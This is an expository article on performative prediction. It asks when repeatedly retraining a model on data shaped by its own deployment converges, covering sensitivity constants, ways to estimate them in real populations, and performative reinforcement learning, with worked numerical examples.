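# Whether people respond to deployed models weakly and smoothly enough for repeated retraining to converge

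## Repeated retraining and the conditions under which it settles

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models that change the thing they predict. A navigation app that forecasts light traffic on a road draws drivers onto it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any forecast published with authority would move the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

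Their reply concerns a single forecast and shows only that a self-consistent one exists. Operators of machine-learning systems instead deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit a new model to those data, deploy it, and repeat. This loop is called repeated retraining, or repeated risk minimization. Whether it converges depends on how people respond to each new model.

### A video site that trains on its own effects

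A video site might use a model to predict how many minutes a visitor will spend on each video, and give the most prominent places to the videos with the highest predictions. Visitors mostly watch what they can see, so a video with a high prediction gets more viewing time than it would have further down the page. The site then adds the viewing records to the training data for its next model.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes the average watch time in this example as the sum of a part that reflects the video's quality and a part proportional to the prediction. Suppose that a video's quality alone would produce 4 minutes of viewing, and that each predicted minute adds half a minute through better placement. A model that predicts 0 leads to 4 minutes of viewing. The next model therefore predicts 4, which leads to 6. Predicting 6 leads to 7, and the sequence converges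 to 8. A prediction of 8 is exactly right, since 4 plus half of 8 is 8, but half of that viewing comes from the placement.

Commercial systems run loops of this kind on short cycles. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lays out the whole Netflix homepage. It is trained on pages Netflix has shown and what viewers did there, such as playing a title, giving it a thumbs-up or abandoning it. Netflix updates the model daily. The engineers warn that repeatedly training on pages made by earlier versions risks degeneration, and partly for that reason they add further training that accounts for how much viewers valued each title. However, viewers can only play or abandon what the page displays, so this feedback also depends on the earlier model. Google engineers had already met a version of the problem when *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues,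 2019) listed "implicit selection biases in user feedback" among the difficulties of ranking videos on a large platform.

### The distribution map and the stable model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which started the field when it first appeared in 2020, introduced the mathematical framework. It represents a model by its parameters, a list of numbers written θ. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the data distribution D(θ) that results when the operator deploys that model. On the video site, D(θ) describes the whole viewing log: which visitors came, which videos they saw, and how long they stayed. The map covers every kind of response, deliberate or not, and describes the population as a whole rather than individuals.

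The map has no memory, so the same model deployed in March and again in September must produce the same data, whatever models were deployed in between. It also assumes that only the model changes the data, and it leaves out the time people take to adjust. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that traffic may settle into a new pattern within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a lender's model treats them.

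Repeated retraining needs one more ingredient, a loss ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly the model θ predicts the data point z. If G(θ) denotes the model with the lowest average loss on the data D(θ), then each round replaces the current model with

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ).

In this idealized version, the operator discards all earlier data and finds the exact best fit at each retraining. Netflix's daily updates instead mix a sample of past data with the latest day's.

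A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model back, so G leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data give the operator no reason to change the model. A stable model need not be the best one, since another model might have less error on the data that its own deployment would produce.

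### What "weak and smooth" means

The guarantee for retraining uses three constants, and the first requires a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every visitor watches 2 minutes longer than before, the distribution of watch times has moved by 2. It has also moved by 2 if a tenth of the visitors watch 20 minutes longer and the rest do not change, so a small change in everybody can give the same distance as a large change in a few.

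The sensitivity constant ε is the largest change in the data distribution per unit of change in the model:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of parameters. When ε is 0, the model has no influence on the data and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. A finite ε makes the response smooth, so similar models must produce similar data. The inequality has to hold for every pair of models, so a population that responds mildly to most changes but strongly to one has a large ε.

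The other two constants are properties of the loss, which the operator chooses. Curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. Formally, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it lies above each of its tangents by at least (γ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. Tilting the loss slightly moves its minimum only a little when γ is large, but can move it a long way when γ is near 0. Smoothness, β, is the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of change in the model or in a data point. The gradient is the vector that gives the direction and rate of the loss's steepest rise as the parameters change, so β limits how strongly a shift in one person's data can pull on the fit.

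### Why retraining shrinks distances

Perdomo and colleagues combine the three constants into what amounts to a single number, the feedback ratio

ρ = εβ/γ.

They prove that if ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵏ times the original distance. Cutting the distance by a factor of a thousand takes at most ten rounds when ρ = 0.5, but can take 66 when ρ = 0.9.

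The argument is short. Compare two possible deployed models, θ and φ, and the models G(θ) and G(φ) that retraining would produce after each.

1. By sensitivity, the data under θ and the data under φ differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. G(φ) is the best fit to the data under φ, so the average gradient there is zero. Switch to the data under θ and keep the model at G(φ). By smoothness, the average gradient can grow to at most β times the shift in the data, or εβ‖θ − φ‖.
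3. By curvature, at any distance d from the best fit the average gradient has size at least γd. The best fit to the data under θ is G(θ), so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ is at most the gradient from the previous step.

Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

One round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together by a factor of at least 1/ρ, if ρ is below 1. A standard result, Banach's fixed-point theorem, then supplies a unique model that G leaves in place. Setting φ equal to that model shows that every round multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. (The steps above assume that the best fit does not sit on the edge of the allowed range of parameters; the full proof covers that case too.)

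Whether a response counts as "weak" depends on the loss. The same human response can give a ρ of 0.2 under a sharply curved loss and a ρ of 5 under a flat one. Facts about people therefore can't settle by themselves whether retraining converges, though a large enough ε will push ρ above 1 for any given loss.

The theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution D(θ) in each round, but real operators have only samples. For exact refitting on samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the models come close to the stable one and stay near it. Their proof requires ρ below one half, and the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of variables recorded about each person.

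### A coin that settles and a target that runs away

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a visible feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The constant μ is the bias that the coin would have without any prediction, and the term with θ is the effect of the prediction on the coin. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. The best fit to the data under θ simply matches the true bias, so retraining sets

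θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining from a start of 0 gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. For this loss β and γ are equal, so ρ is 0.25, and the distance to the stable model shrinks to exactly a quarter of its previous value in each round.

When X is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability about 0.77, which matches how often heads comes up. But the model with the lowest average loss on the data its own deployment produces has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. Its loss is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. When X is 1, it predicts heads with probability 0.9, although the true probability after its own influence is 0.8. It is miscalibrated, but it has lower loss because it makes the coin more predictable. Retraining will not settle on this model, because an operator who deployed it would see the overstatement in the data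 and correct it.

Now consider a target whose mean is 1 + 1.2θ when the deployed prediction is θ, again with squared error. In linear examples like these, the feedback slope b is how far the best next prediction moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit. For the coin b is 0.25, and here b and ρ are both 1.2. Retraining from 0 gives predictions of 1, 2.2 and 3.64, which continue to grow without limit.

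| Round | Coin: θ | Distance from 0.267 | Runaway target: θ | Distance from −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.267 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.017 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.004 | 3.64 | 8.64 |

The runaway target has a stable model at −5, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. An operator who started there would stay, but from anywhere else, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from −5 by 1.2. Retraining can therefore move away from a self-consistent prediction, so the existence shown in the 1954 results does not imply the convergence shown in the 2020 theorem.

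### Tight in the worst case, loose in most others

No proof that uses only ε, β and γ can guarantee convergence when ρ is above 1. The runaway target meets every other condition of the theorem and diverges, and Perdomo and colleagues construct further examples to show that each condition is necessary. The curvature condition is perhaps the surprising one, because without it retraining can fail to converge however small ε is. In one example, the loss is yθ, which is linear in θ, θ is confined to the range from −1 to 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. A linear loss is lowest at one end of the range, in this case the end whose sign is opposite to that of y. Retraining from 1 therefore gives −1, then 1, then −1, forever. A loss with a kink can produce a similar oscillation even when it is strongly convex.

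The condition ρ < 1 is the right cutoff for a guarantee that has to cover every population and every loss with the same three constants. It is sufficient for convergence, but in a particular case it may be far from necessary, because ρ multiplies worst cases that need not occur together and counts changes in the data that don't affect the fit.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge when ρ is below 1, but it can also converge when ρ is well above 1. Suppose that deploying θ makes half of the outcomes equal 1 + 3θ and the other half 1 − 3θ. The data distribution moves by 3 for each unit of change in θ, so ρ is 3 under squared error. But the mean outcome is 1 for every θ, and minimizing squared error fits the mean, so retraining reaches 1 in a single round and stays there.

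Similarly, in Hardt's watch-time model of the video site, a new ranking can change how often each video appears in the log by any amount, as long as no video drops out. These changes can move the distributions very far apart, but they don't affect the fit because the model's prediction for each video is fitted separately. Plain retraining then converges from every start exactly when b lies between −1 and 1. For this model, b is therefore the number to measure, and ρ may greatly overstate it.

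In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, repeated retraining sometimes converged even where their theory did not guarantee it. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset and let simulated loan applicants lower their predicted risk of default by shifting three of their ten features (use of credit lines, number of open lines, number of real estate loans) by an amount proportional to ε. With their choice of loss, the guarantee for full retraining applied only when ε was below a cutoff of at most about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only value they tried below it. They also tried a gentler procedure that takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting the model completely. Its theoretical cutoff is stricter, and every value of ε in the experiment exceeded it, but the procedure still converged when ε was small and diverged only when ε was large. The simulated applicants followed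 a formula, so the experiment tests the mathematics and doesn't show how far real applicants would go.

A system with ρ above 1 may therefore still settle, but it is not guaranteed to. A measured ρ of 3 would not be evidence of instability on its own.

### Where the assumption came from

Perdomo and colleagues assumed a finite ε because no guarantee is possible without some restriction on the distribution map. If the response flips at a threshold, for example, there may be no stable model. They chose the Wasserstein distance partly because its mathematics is well developed. They supported the assumption with the intuition that decisions made with similar models should lead to similar data, and they showed that some simple families of distributions satisfy it. They offered no measurements of people, and the theorem did not require any.

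Measuring a distribution map directly would require deploying many different models on a real population and waiting for people to respond to each one. Kehrenberg and colleagues, who reviewed the literature in 2026, knew of no work that had done this and noted that it could be very expensive or even unethical.

Some researchers in the field doubt the assumption that people respond weakly and smoothly to deployed models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) write that earlier analyses covered only very weak and smoothly varying influence. They say this excluded important domains such as medicine and education, where people act on whether a score is above a cutoff. In another paper, Hardt calls the influence of models in real settings a "first-order term". Both papers prove results that relax the assumption, which gives Farina, Perdomo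 and Hardt some reason to stress its limits, but Perdomo and Hardt are two of the four people who introduced it.

The condition ρ < 1 is thus a claim about people, although it was introduced into the theory for convenience. It can be tested against evidence on how people click, adapt to rules, form beliefs and change their tastes.

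## What the sensitivity constant measures in people, and how it can be estimated

The sensitivity constant ε relates a change in a population's data to a change in a model's parameters. People outside the organization that runs the model almost never see its parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that individuals are unlikely to react to particular parameters unless most of them are data scientists. A change in the parameters affects the data through several steps, only some of which involve human behaviour.

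### From parameters to data

When a bank prices loans by predicted risk, new model parameters change the predicted risks, and the bank's pricing rule turns those into interest rates. Borrowers respond to the rates by paying, falling behind or going to another bank. Their combined responses form the records on which the bank trains its next model.

If each step has a largest rate of change, the sensitivity of the whole chain is at most the product of those rates. Suppose predicted risk moves by up to 10 percentage points per unit of parameter change, the bank charges 0.2 points more interest for each point of risk, and each extra point of interest raises the default rate by 0.3 points. The default rate then moves by at most 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points per unit of parameter change. Only the factor of 0.3 describes borrowers. If the bank doubles its markup for risk, this bound doubles to 1.2,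 although borrowers are as sensitive to interest as before.

The training data can also change when nobody's behaviour does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews several kinds of feedback loop, including this kind. A bank that learns about repayment only from the loans it approved changes its training data by approving different people. That effect alone can make ε large even if nobody responds to the model.

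People's response to a model is simplest when each person's outcome depends only on that person's own features and prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies this case, in which predictions change outcomes but not features. For example, a patient's predicted risk of heart disease may affect whether the disease develops, but it cannot change the patient's age or smoking history. Researchers then need to measure how much the outcome changes when the prediction changes.

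### Units and parametrization

A value of ε can't be interpreted without its units. For the biased coin of the previous section, ε was 0.25 with θ measured as a fraction. If θ is measured in percentage points instead, ε falls to 0.0025, even though the coin hasn't changed.

The feedback ratio ρ avoids this problem if β measures only the effect of changes in the data point, as in the version of the theorem in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). A change of units then alters β and γ by amounts that exactly offset the change in ε, so ρ for the coin stays at 0.25. This works only when every quantity in the record is rescaled by the same factor. In a record that holds income in dollars and a number of credit lines, someone who earns 100 dollars more has moved a hundred times as far as someone who opens one more credit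 line. An analyst has to decide how many dollars count as one credit line, and that decision can change both ε and ρ.

Neural networks pose a harder problem, because very different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b. It predicts x when a = b = 1, and also when a = 100 and b = 0.01. Adding 0.01 to b raises the predictions by 1% in the first case but doubles them in the second. If a has no upper limit, a fixed change in b can change the predictions by any amount. No finite ε then holds for every pair of parameter settings, even if people react only mildly to the predictions they receive.

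A measurement based on parameter distance also applies to only one model architecture. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator who had recorded a population's response to many parameter settings could not reuse the records after changing the architecture, because the new parameters would mean something else.

### Measuring change in predictions or errors

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, argue that no major application justifies sensitivity to parameters. They make the data depend on the prediction function f instead, so two networks that always give the same predictions must bring about the same data. Their condition is

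χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².

The right side is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions over the original population. The left side is the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each group's share of the data, divides by the group's share under f, and sums the results. A group that grows from 1% to 2% of the data contributes far more than one that grows from 50% to 51%. A group that grows from nothing makes the divergence infinite, so the condition rules out any model that leads people to do something nobody did before.

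In return, the loss only has to be strongly convex in the prediction. Squared error meets this requirement for any network, however its predictions depend on the parameters. Retraining converges if √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, where γ is now the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction and M is its largest slope. The constant C limits how far a deployment can shrink any group's share of the population. For example, C = 4 is enough if no group falls below a quarter of its original share.

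This guarantee covers sets of models in which the average of any two is also in the set. The set of networks of a fixed size usually isn't like this. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stable model, and their proof requires the ratio to be below 1/2.

Their example shows how demanding the condition can be. A simulated lender rejects each applicant with probability f + δ, where f is the applicant's predicted risk, and rejected applicants replace the easily changed entries in their records with those of another person chosen at random. For a network, the guarantee needs δ above two thirds, so the lender would have to reject even the safest applicants more than two thirds of the time.

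Mofakhami and colleagues show that keeping the Wasserstein distance and replacing parameters with predictions does not guarantee convergence. They construct a case that meets all the other conditions but in which retraining alternates between two models forever, however small ε is.

Khorsandi and colleagues improve the prediction-based version by averaging the difference in predictions over the data that results from deploying the model, instead of over the original population. This removes the constant C, and the condition becomes √ε·M/γ < 1. They also prove that this rate is the best possible for plain retraining under their assumptions, and that the same holds for the original rate of εβ/γ.

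Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, measure the change in the data by its effect on a model's errors. They compare one model's average error on the data from each of two deployments. An operator can calculate this difference from samples. The difference also ignores changes in the data that do not affect the model's fit, which the Wasserstein distance counts in full. The paper works out the method for classifiers that minimize the hinge loss plus a penalty on large parameters. Retraining these classifiers converges if ε times a weight w is below 1, where w sets how much the data count relative to the penalty. Zhong, Liu and Liu write that the method extends to other tasks such as ranking and regression.

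The operator controls w, as Zhong and colleagues stress, but a small w gives the data less influence on the model. It also changes the retrained models at which the definition compares errors, so the operator would have to estimate ε again. The definition also still divides by the distance between parameters.

| Type of sensitivity | Change in the model | Change in the data | Retraining converges if |
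|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-based | Distance between parameters | Wasserstein distance | εβ/γ < 1 |
| Prediction-based | Difference in predictions for the original population | Chi-squared divergence | √(Cε)·M/γ < 1 |
| Prediction-based, reweighted | Difference in predictions for the deployed model's own data | Chi-squared divergence | √ε·M/γ < 1 |
| Error-based | Distance between parameters | Difference in one model's errors | εw < 1 |

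The symbol ε stands for a different number in each row, so a value measured under one definition cannot be used in another definition's condition. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, still uses the parameter-based definition. That definition causes little trouble when the whole model is one meaningful number, such as a cutoff score.

### How individual jumps average out

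Individual responses are often all-or-nothing. A student either signs up for a preparation course or doesn't, even when the cutoff changes only slightly. The sensitivity constant can still be small, because it describes the whole population's data.

Suppose each person's score rises by 20 points once the cutoff passes that person's threshold. Although everyone responds in this same way, ε depends on how the thresholds are spread across the population. If they are spread evenly over 100 points, raising the cutoff by one point triggers a response from 1% of people and raises the average score by 0.2 points, so ε is 0.2. If they are spread evenly over 5 points, the same change triggers a response from 20% of people, and ε is 4. If everyone has the same threshold, an arbitrarily small change in the cutoff can move the average by 20 points, so no finite ε exists.

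In general, ε here is the size of the jump times the share of thresholds in the most crowded one-point stretch, so a single cluster of thresholds is enough to make it large. For example, if half the thresholds lie within a 5-point range and the other half are spread over 100 points, ε is 2.1.

Imperfect knowledge also spreads responses out. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proposes a model in which each person responds to the true cutoff plus their own random error. In the threshold example, suppose that everyone has the same threshold but misjudges the cutoff by a normally distributed error. A standard deviation of 10 points gives an ε of about 0.8, and a standard deviation of 2 points gives about 4. The errors have to be independent, because if everyone learns the cutoff from the same wrong newspaper article, they all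 change their behavior at once.

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite evidence that real populations look smoother than a model of perfectly informed, calculating people predicts. In that model, people either move exactly to the cutoff or don't move, which leaves a spike at the cutoff and an empty stretch below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no such break, although many lenders used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show breaks at the pass marks, because teachers adjusted the grades of students who had just missed. The breaks disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

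This is evidence about the shape of the data under one rule, whereas ε measures how much the data shift when the rule changes. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly over 100 points, and each applicant will raise their score by up to 20 points if that is enough to reach the cutoff. A fifth of them end up exactly at the cutoff, which creates a large spike. If the cutoff rises slightly, most of that group moves up with it and a few people give up and fall back, so the Wasserstein sensitivity is only 0.4. Whether a distribution has a spike or is smooth therefore doesn't establish whether ε is large or small.

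### What an experiment can establish

The most direct test deploys two models and compares the data. Estimating the full Wasserstein distance is impractical when records contain many variables, but a comparison of averages is easy. The difference between two averages is never larger than the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, because moving the average by 2 minutes requires moving probability mass by at least 2 minutes on average. Hence

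ε ≥ (difference in means) / (distance between the models).

If two models' predictions for a video differ by half a minute and average viewing differs by 0.6 minutes, ε is at least 1.2. With squared error, β and γ can be equal, so ρ is also at least 1.2 and the condition that guarantees convergence fails, though retraining may still converge, as the previous section showed. In practice the operator estimates the difference in average viewing from a sample, and should use the low end of its confidence interval.

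A small difference is much less informative. If average viewing had differed by 0.05 minutes, the lower bound on ε would be only 0.1, and the true value could be any larger number. The spread of viewing times could change a great deal while the averages matched, and the experiment might have ended before people finished adjusting. The condition also covers every pair of models, while the experiment compared only one.

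A single pair of cutoffs can give a badly wrong estimate, as the threshold populations show. If one deployed cutoff is below everybody's threshold and another is 100 points higher, above everybody's threshold, the average score rises by 20 points in each population, so the estimate is 0.2 for all three. The true value is 0.2 in one population, 4 in another, and not finite in the third. Cutoffs closer together would reveal the difference, but their effects are smaller and harder to detect. In the evenly spread population, cutoffs one point apart change the average by only 0.2 points, and measuring that change with the same relative precision takes about 10,000 times as many people.

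Tests can therefore refute the condition ρ < 1 but cannot confirm it without further assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the slope of the average response changes. If the slope never changes by more than 0.01 per point of cutoff, tests at every tenth point determine the slope in between to within 0.1. But that limit is another claim about people, and it would fail if many people's thresholds fell within even one narrow range of cutoffs.

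Another problem is that such tests usually give each model to a random half of the users, whereas the distribution D(θ) describes what happens when everyone gets the model θ. A navigation app that sends 1% of drivers down a side road may save them ten minutes, but if it sends everyone, the road jams.

Competition for scarce resources also distorts the comparison. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that when a school with a fixed budget helps one student, another may get less help. If a new model shifts tutoring from one half of the students to the other, the two halves will differ even if the school graduates as many students as before. A test that randomizes individuals can therefore overstate the effect of a full deployment as well as understate it, and the difference in means is then no longer a valid lower bound on ε. Randomizing whole cities or school districts captures the effects that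 spread within each one but leaves far fewer units to compare.

### Estimating the feedback slope from three models

An operator who already retrains on everyone's data has another option. Hardt shows that, if the best next prediction depends linearly on the deployed one, three successive models reveal the feedback slope b. Any constant part of the response cancels when one model is subtracted from the next, which leaves

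b = (θₜ₊₂ − θₜ₊₁) / (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

The coin produced the sequence 0, 0.2, 0.25. The first change is 0.2 and the second is 0.05, so b = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which is correct. Without further retraining, the operator can also work out the coin's own bias, 0.2, and the stable model, 0.2/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.267. The method works even when retraining doesn't converge. The runaway target's first three predictions were 0, 1 and 2.2, which give an estimate of 1.2/1 = 1.2.

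Hardt's version for a model that makes many predictions combines them all into one estimate. When the slope b differs between items, this estimate gives the most weight to the items whose predictions changed most. For example, suppose one video has a slope of 0.2 and its prediction has just moved by 1 minute, while another has a slope of 1.2 and its prediction has just moved by 0.1 minutes. The combined estimate is 0.21, which suggests that retraining will converge, even though the second video's prediction is diverging. Hardt's alternative, computing the ratio separately for each item, avoids this problem but needs enough data on every item.

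The estimator fails when the response drifts, because it treats every change in the fit as an effect of the previous model. Suppose the coin's own bias rises from 0.2 to 0.25 before the second retraining, for reasons unrelated to the model. The sequence is then 0, 0.2, 0.3, and the estimate is 0.5. If the bias falls to 0.15 instead, the sequence is 0, 0.2, 0.2, and the estimate is 0, as if there were no feedback. In Hardt's equations, once the response can drift, ratios of successive changes do not isolate b unless one restricts how the response may evolve.

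Sampling error similarly distorts the estimate once retraining has nearly settled, because the changes being compared are then tiny. An error of 0.01 in the third coin model shifts the estimate by 0.05. The same error two rounds later would shift it by 0.8.

Comparing two randomized groups at the same time removes drift, which affects both groups equally, but misses effects that spread between people. Deploying models one after another to the whole population and comparing the results includes those effects but doesn't remove drift.

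### Response rates and randomized predictions

A simpler quantity is the share of people whose data change at all, which Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) call the performative response rate in *Performative Learning Theory*. If the data change for m people in a random sample of n, m/n estimates the population rate, and a standard formula gives an upper confidence limit.

The response rate gives an upper bound on the change in the data, and a difference in means gives a lower bound. If at most 3% of people change, and no two records can be more than 100 points apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most 3 points. That bound does not limit how people would respond to a different model, and Rodemann and colleagues assume a finite sensitivity constant when they extend their results to repeated retraining.

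Rodemann and colleagues apply the method to German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3.0%) had at least one recorded feature change within two weeks, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.1% for the population. But records of the predictions that job centres used are rarely available, and the researchers present the case only as an illustration. The 3.0% includes people whose records would have changed without any model. To estimate the response to predictions, researchers would have to subtract the rate in a comparable group that received none.

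Generalizing from a sample to the population is also risky when the sample isn't random, and companies often test a new model in one place first. Rodemann and colleagues describe a worst case in which drivers in San Francisco follow a routing app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers across the wider Bay Area do the opposite.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test whether predictions affect outcomes at all. They assign predictions of 0 or 1 at random and compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. Comparing people who received different predictions from a working model would not answer the question, because those people already differed in risk. For example, patients with a high predicted risk of dying die more often whether or not anyone acts on the prediction.

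If the outcome has probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

for a test at the 5% level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 190 people per group, and a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 19,200. Even these numbers are optimistic. At that size the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time.

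Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. They found an example in data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommendations at random. They treated the position on the page as the prediction and detected an effect on men's clicks in the full data. The effect was so small that they detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000.

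For the coin, this test would recover the feedback slope. Averaged over the two values of the feature, heads comes up 62.5% of the time after a prediction of 1 and 37.5% after a prediction of 0, a difference of 0.25. But the test compares only the two most extreme predictions, so in general it has the same weakness as two widely spaced cutoffs.

It also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If a high predicted risk of dropping out motivates half of the students and discourages the other half equally, the two groups being compared will have the same dropout rate. A null result therefore does not show that predictions have no effect, as Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge. Outcomes such as graduation or default also take years to observe, and in medicine it may be unethical to assign predictions at random.

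## The condition in reinforcement learning and in training on human feedback

The models discussed so far make predictions, whereas reinforcement learning trains a system to act, often through a long series of decisions. Developers use it to train language models on human judgments. People can respond to the system's actions just as they respond to predictions.

### States, actions and occupancy measures

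A music service that picks one song after another faces a reinforcement-learning problem. At each step the listener is in some state, such as "just started" or "about to leave", and the service takes an action by choosing a song. The service receives a reward, perhaps 1 if the listener plays the song to the end and 0 otherwise. The listener then moves to a new state, whose probability depends on the old state and the song. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

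The service's goal is to find the policy with the highest total reward, where a discount factor κ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With κ = 0.9, a reward is multiplied by 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third.

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are fixed. It allows for a listener who tends to leave after three songs by the same artist, but not for listeners who become quicker to leave because the service has adopted a more repetitive policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) drop this assumption in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* and let the deployed policy change both. One of their examples is a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

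They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d. The number d(s, a) says how often the system takes action a in state s on average, with later visits discounted. These numbers add up to 1/(1 − κ), which is 10 when κ = 0.9. If r_d and P_d are the rewards and transition probabilities that follow when the operator deploys d, the two sensitivity constants ε_r and ε_p are the smallest numbers for which

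‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖

for every pair d and d′. For the music service, ε_r limits how much listeners' enjoyment of each song can change, and ε_p limits how much their movement between states can change. Both constants compare the response with what the system does, so they avoid the problem that different neural-network parameters can produce the same behavior.

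The definitions assume that people have finished adjusting before the next round, although later work lets the environment shift gradually. The definitions are also hard to check. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the smoothness assumption can fail when other agents always choose their best response, because a best response can change abruptly.

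### Why retraining needs a penalty

In each round of retraining, the operator observes the rewards and transitions under the current policy, computes the best policy for them, and deploys it. Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable policy exists whenever ε_r and ε_p are finite. But the total reward, the sum of d(s, a) times r(s, a), is linear in d and so has no curvature. Retraining can therefore cycle however weak the response is, as with the linear loss in the first section.

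Suppose the music service has only one state and chooses between jazz and pop. Listeners slightly prefer whichever they hear less. If the share of jazz is θ, a jazz song earns 0.5 − 0.1(θ − ½) and a pop song earns 0.5 + 0.1(θ − ½). At 60% jazz, pop earns 0.51 and jazz 0.49, so retraining switches entirely to pop. Jazz then earns 0.55 and pop 0.45, so the next round switches entirely to jazz, and the service alternates forever.

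Mandal and colleagues restore the curvature by subtracting a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², from the total reward, where λ is the regularization weight. The penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly over states and actions. In the music example with κ = 0.9, ε_r is 0.01. With λ = 0.02, retraining moves the share of jazz from 60% to 45%, then to 52.5%, and it converges to 50%. With λ = 0.005, the share moves from 60% to 30%, then to 90%, and soon alternates between 0% and 100%. The exact cutoff for convergence is λ = 0.01, the same as ε_r.

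As with the coin in the first section, the stable policy need not be the best one. In another example from Mandal and colleagues, actions *a* and *b* each earn ½ when the system never takes *a*. The more often it takes *a*, the less *a* earns and the more *b* earns. Always taking *b* is stable, but taking *a* a quarter of the time earns more because it raises the reward from *b*. With a response of 0.2 and κ = 0.9, the stable policy earns a total of 5 and the mixed one earns 5.25. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for pursuing only stable policies.

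### The theorem in numbers

For an environment with S states, Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to the stable policy of the penalized problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − κ)⁴.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable policy by at most the right side divided by λ, so this quotient corresponds to the feedback ratio ρ. Changes in transitions raise the required λ more than changes in rewards do. With 10 states, a unit of ε_p adds 25 times as much as a unit of ε_r.

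The requirement is strict even when transitions are fixed (ε_p = 0). For 10 states and κ = 0.9, λ must exceed 7.6 million × ε_r. If λ = 1, the reward sensitivity ε_r must be below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If ε_r is 0.01, as in the music example, λ must be above about 76,000.

A λ of 76,000 makes the rewards almost irrelevant. If each state has two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10. Even a policy that visits all 20 state-action pairs equally, 0.5 times each, incurs a penalty of about 190,000. Reducing that penalty by 0.006% would justify giving up all of the reward. The best policy therefore spreads its visits about as evenly as the transitions allow, regardless of what people enjoy. Retraining converges because the operator barely responds to the data.

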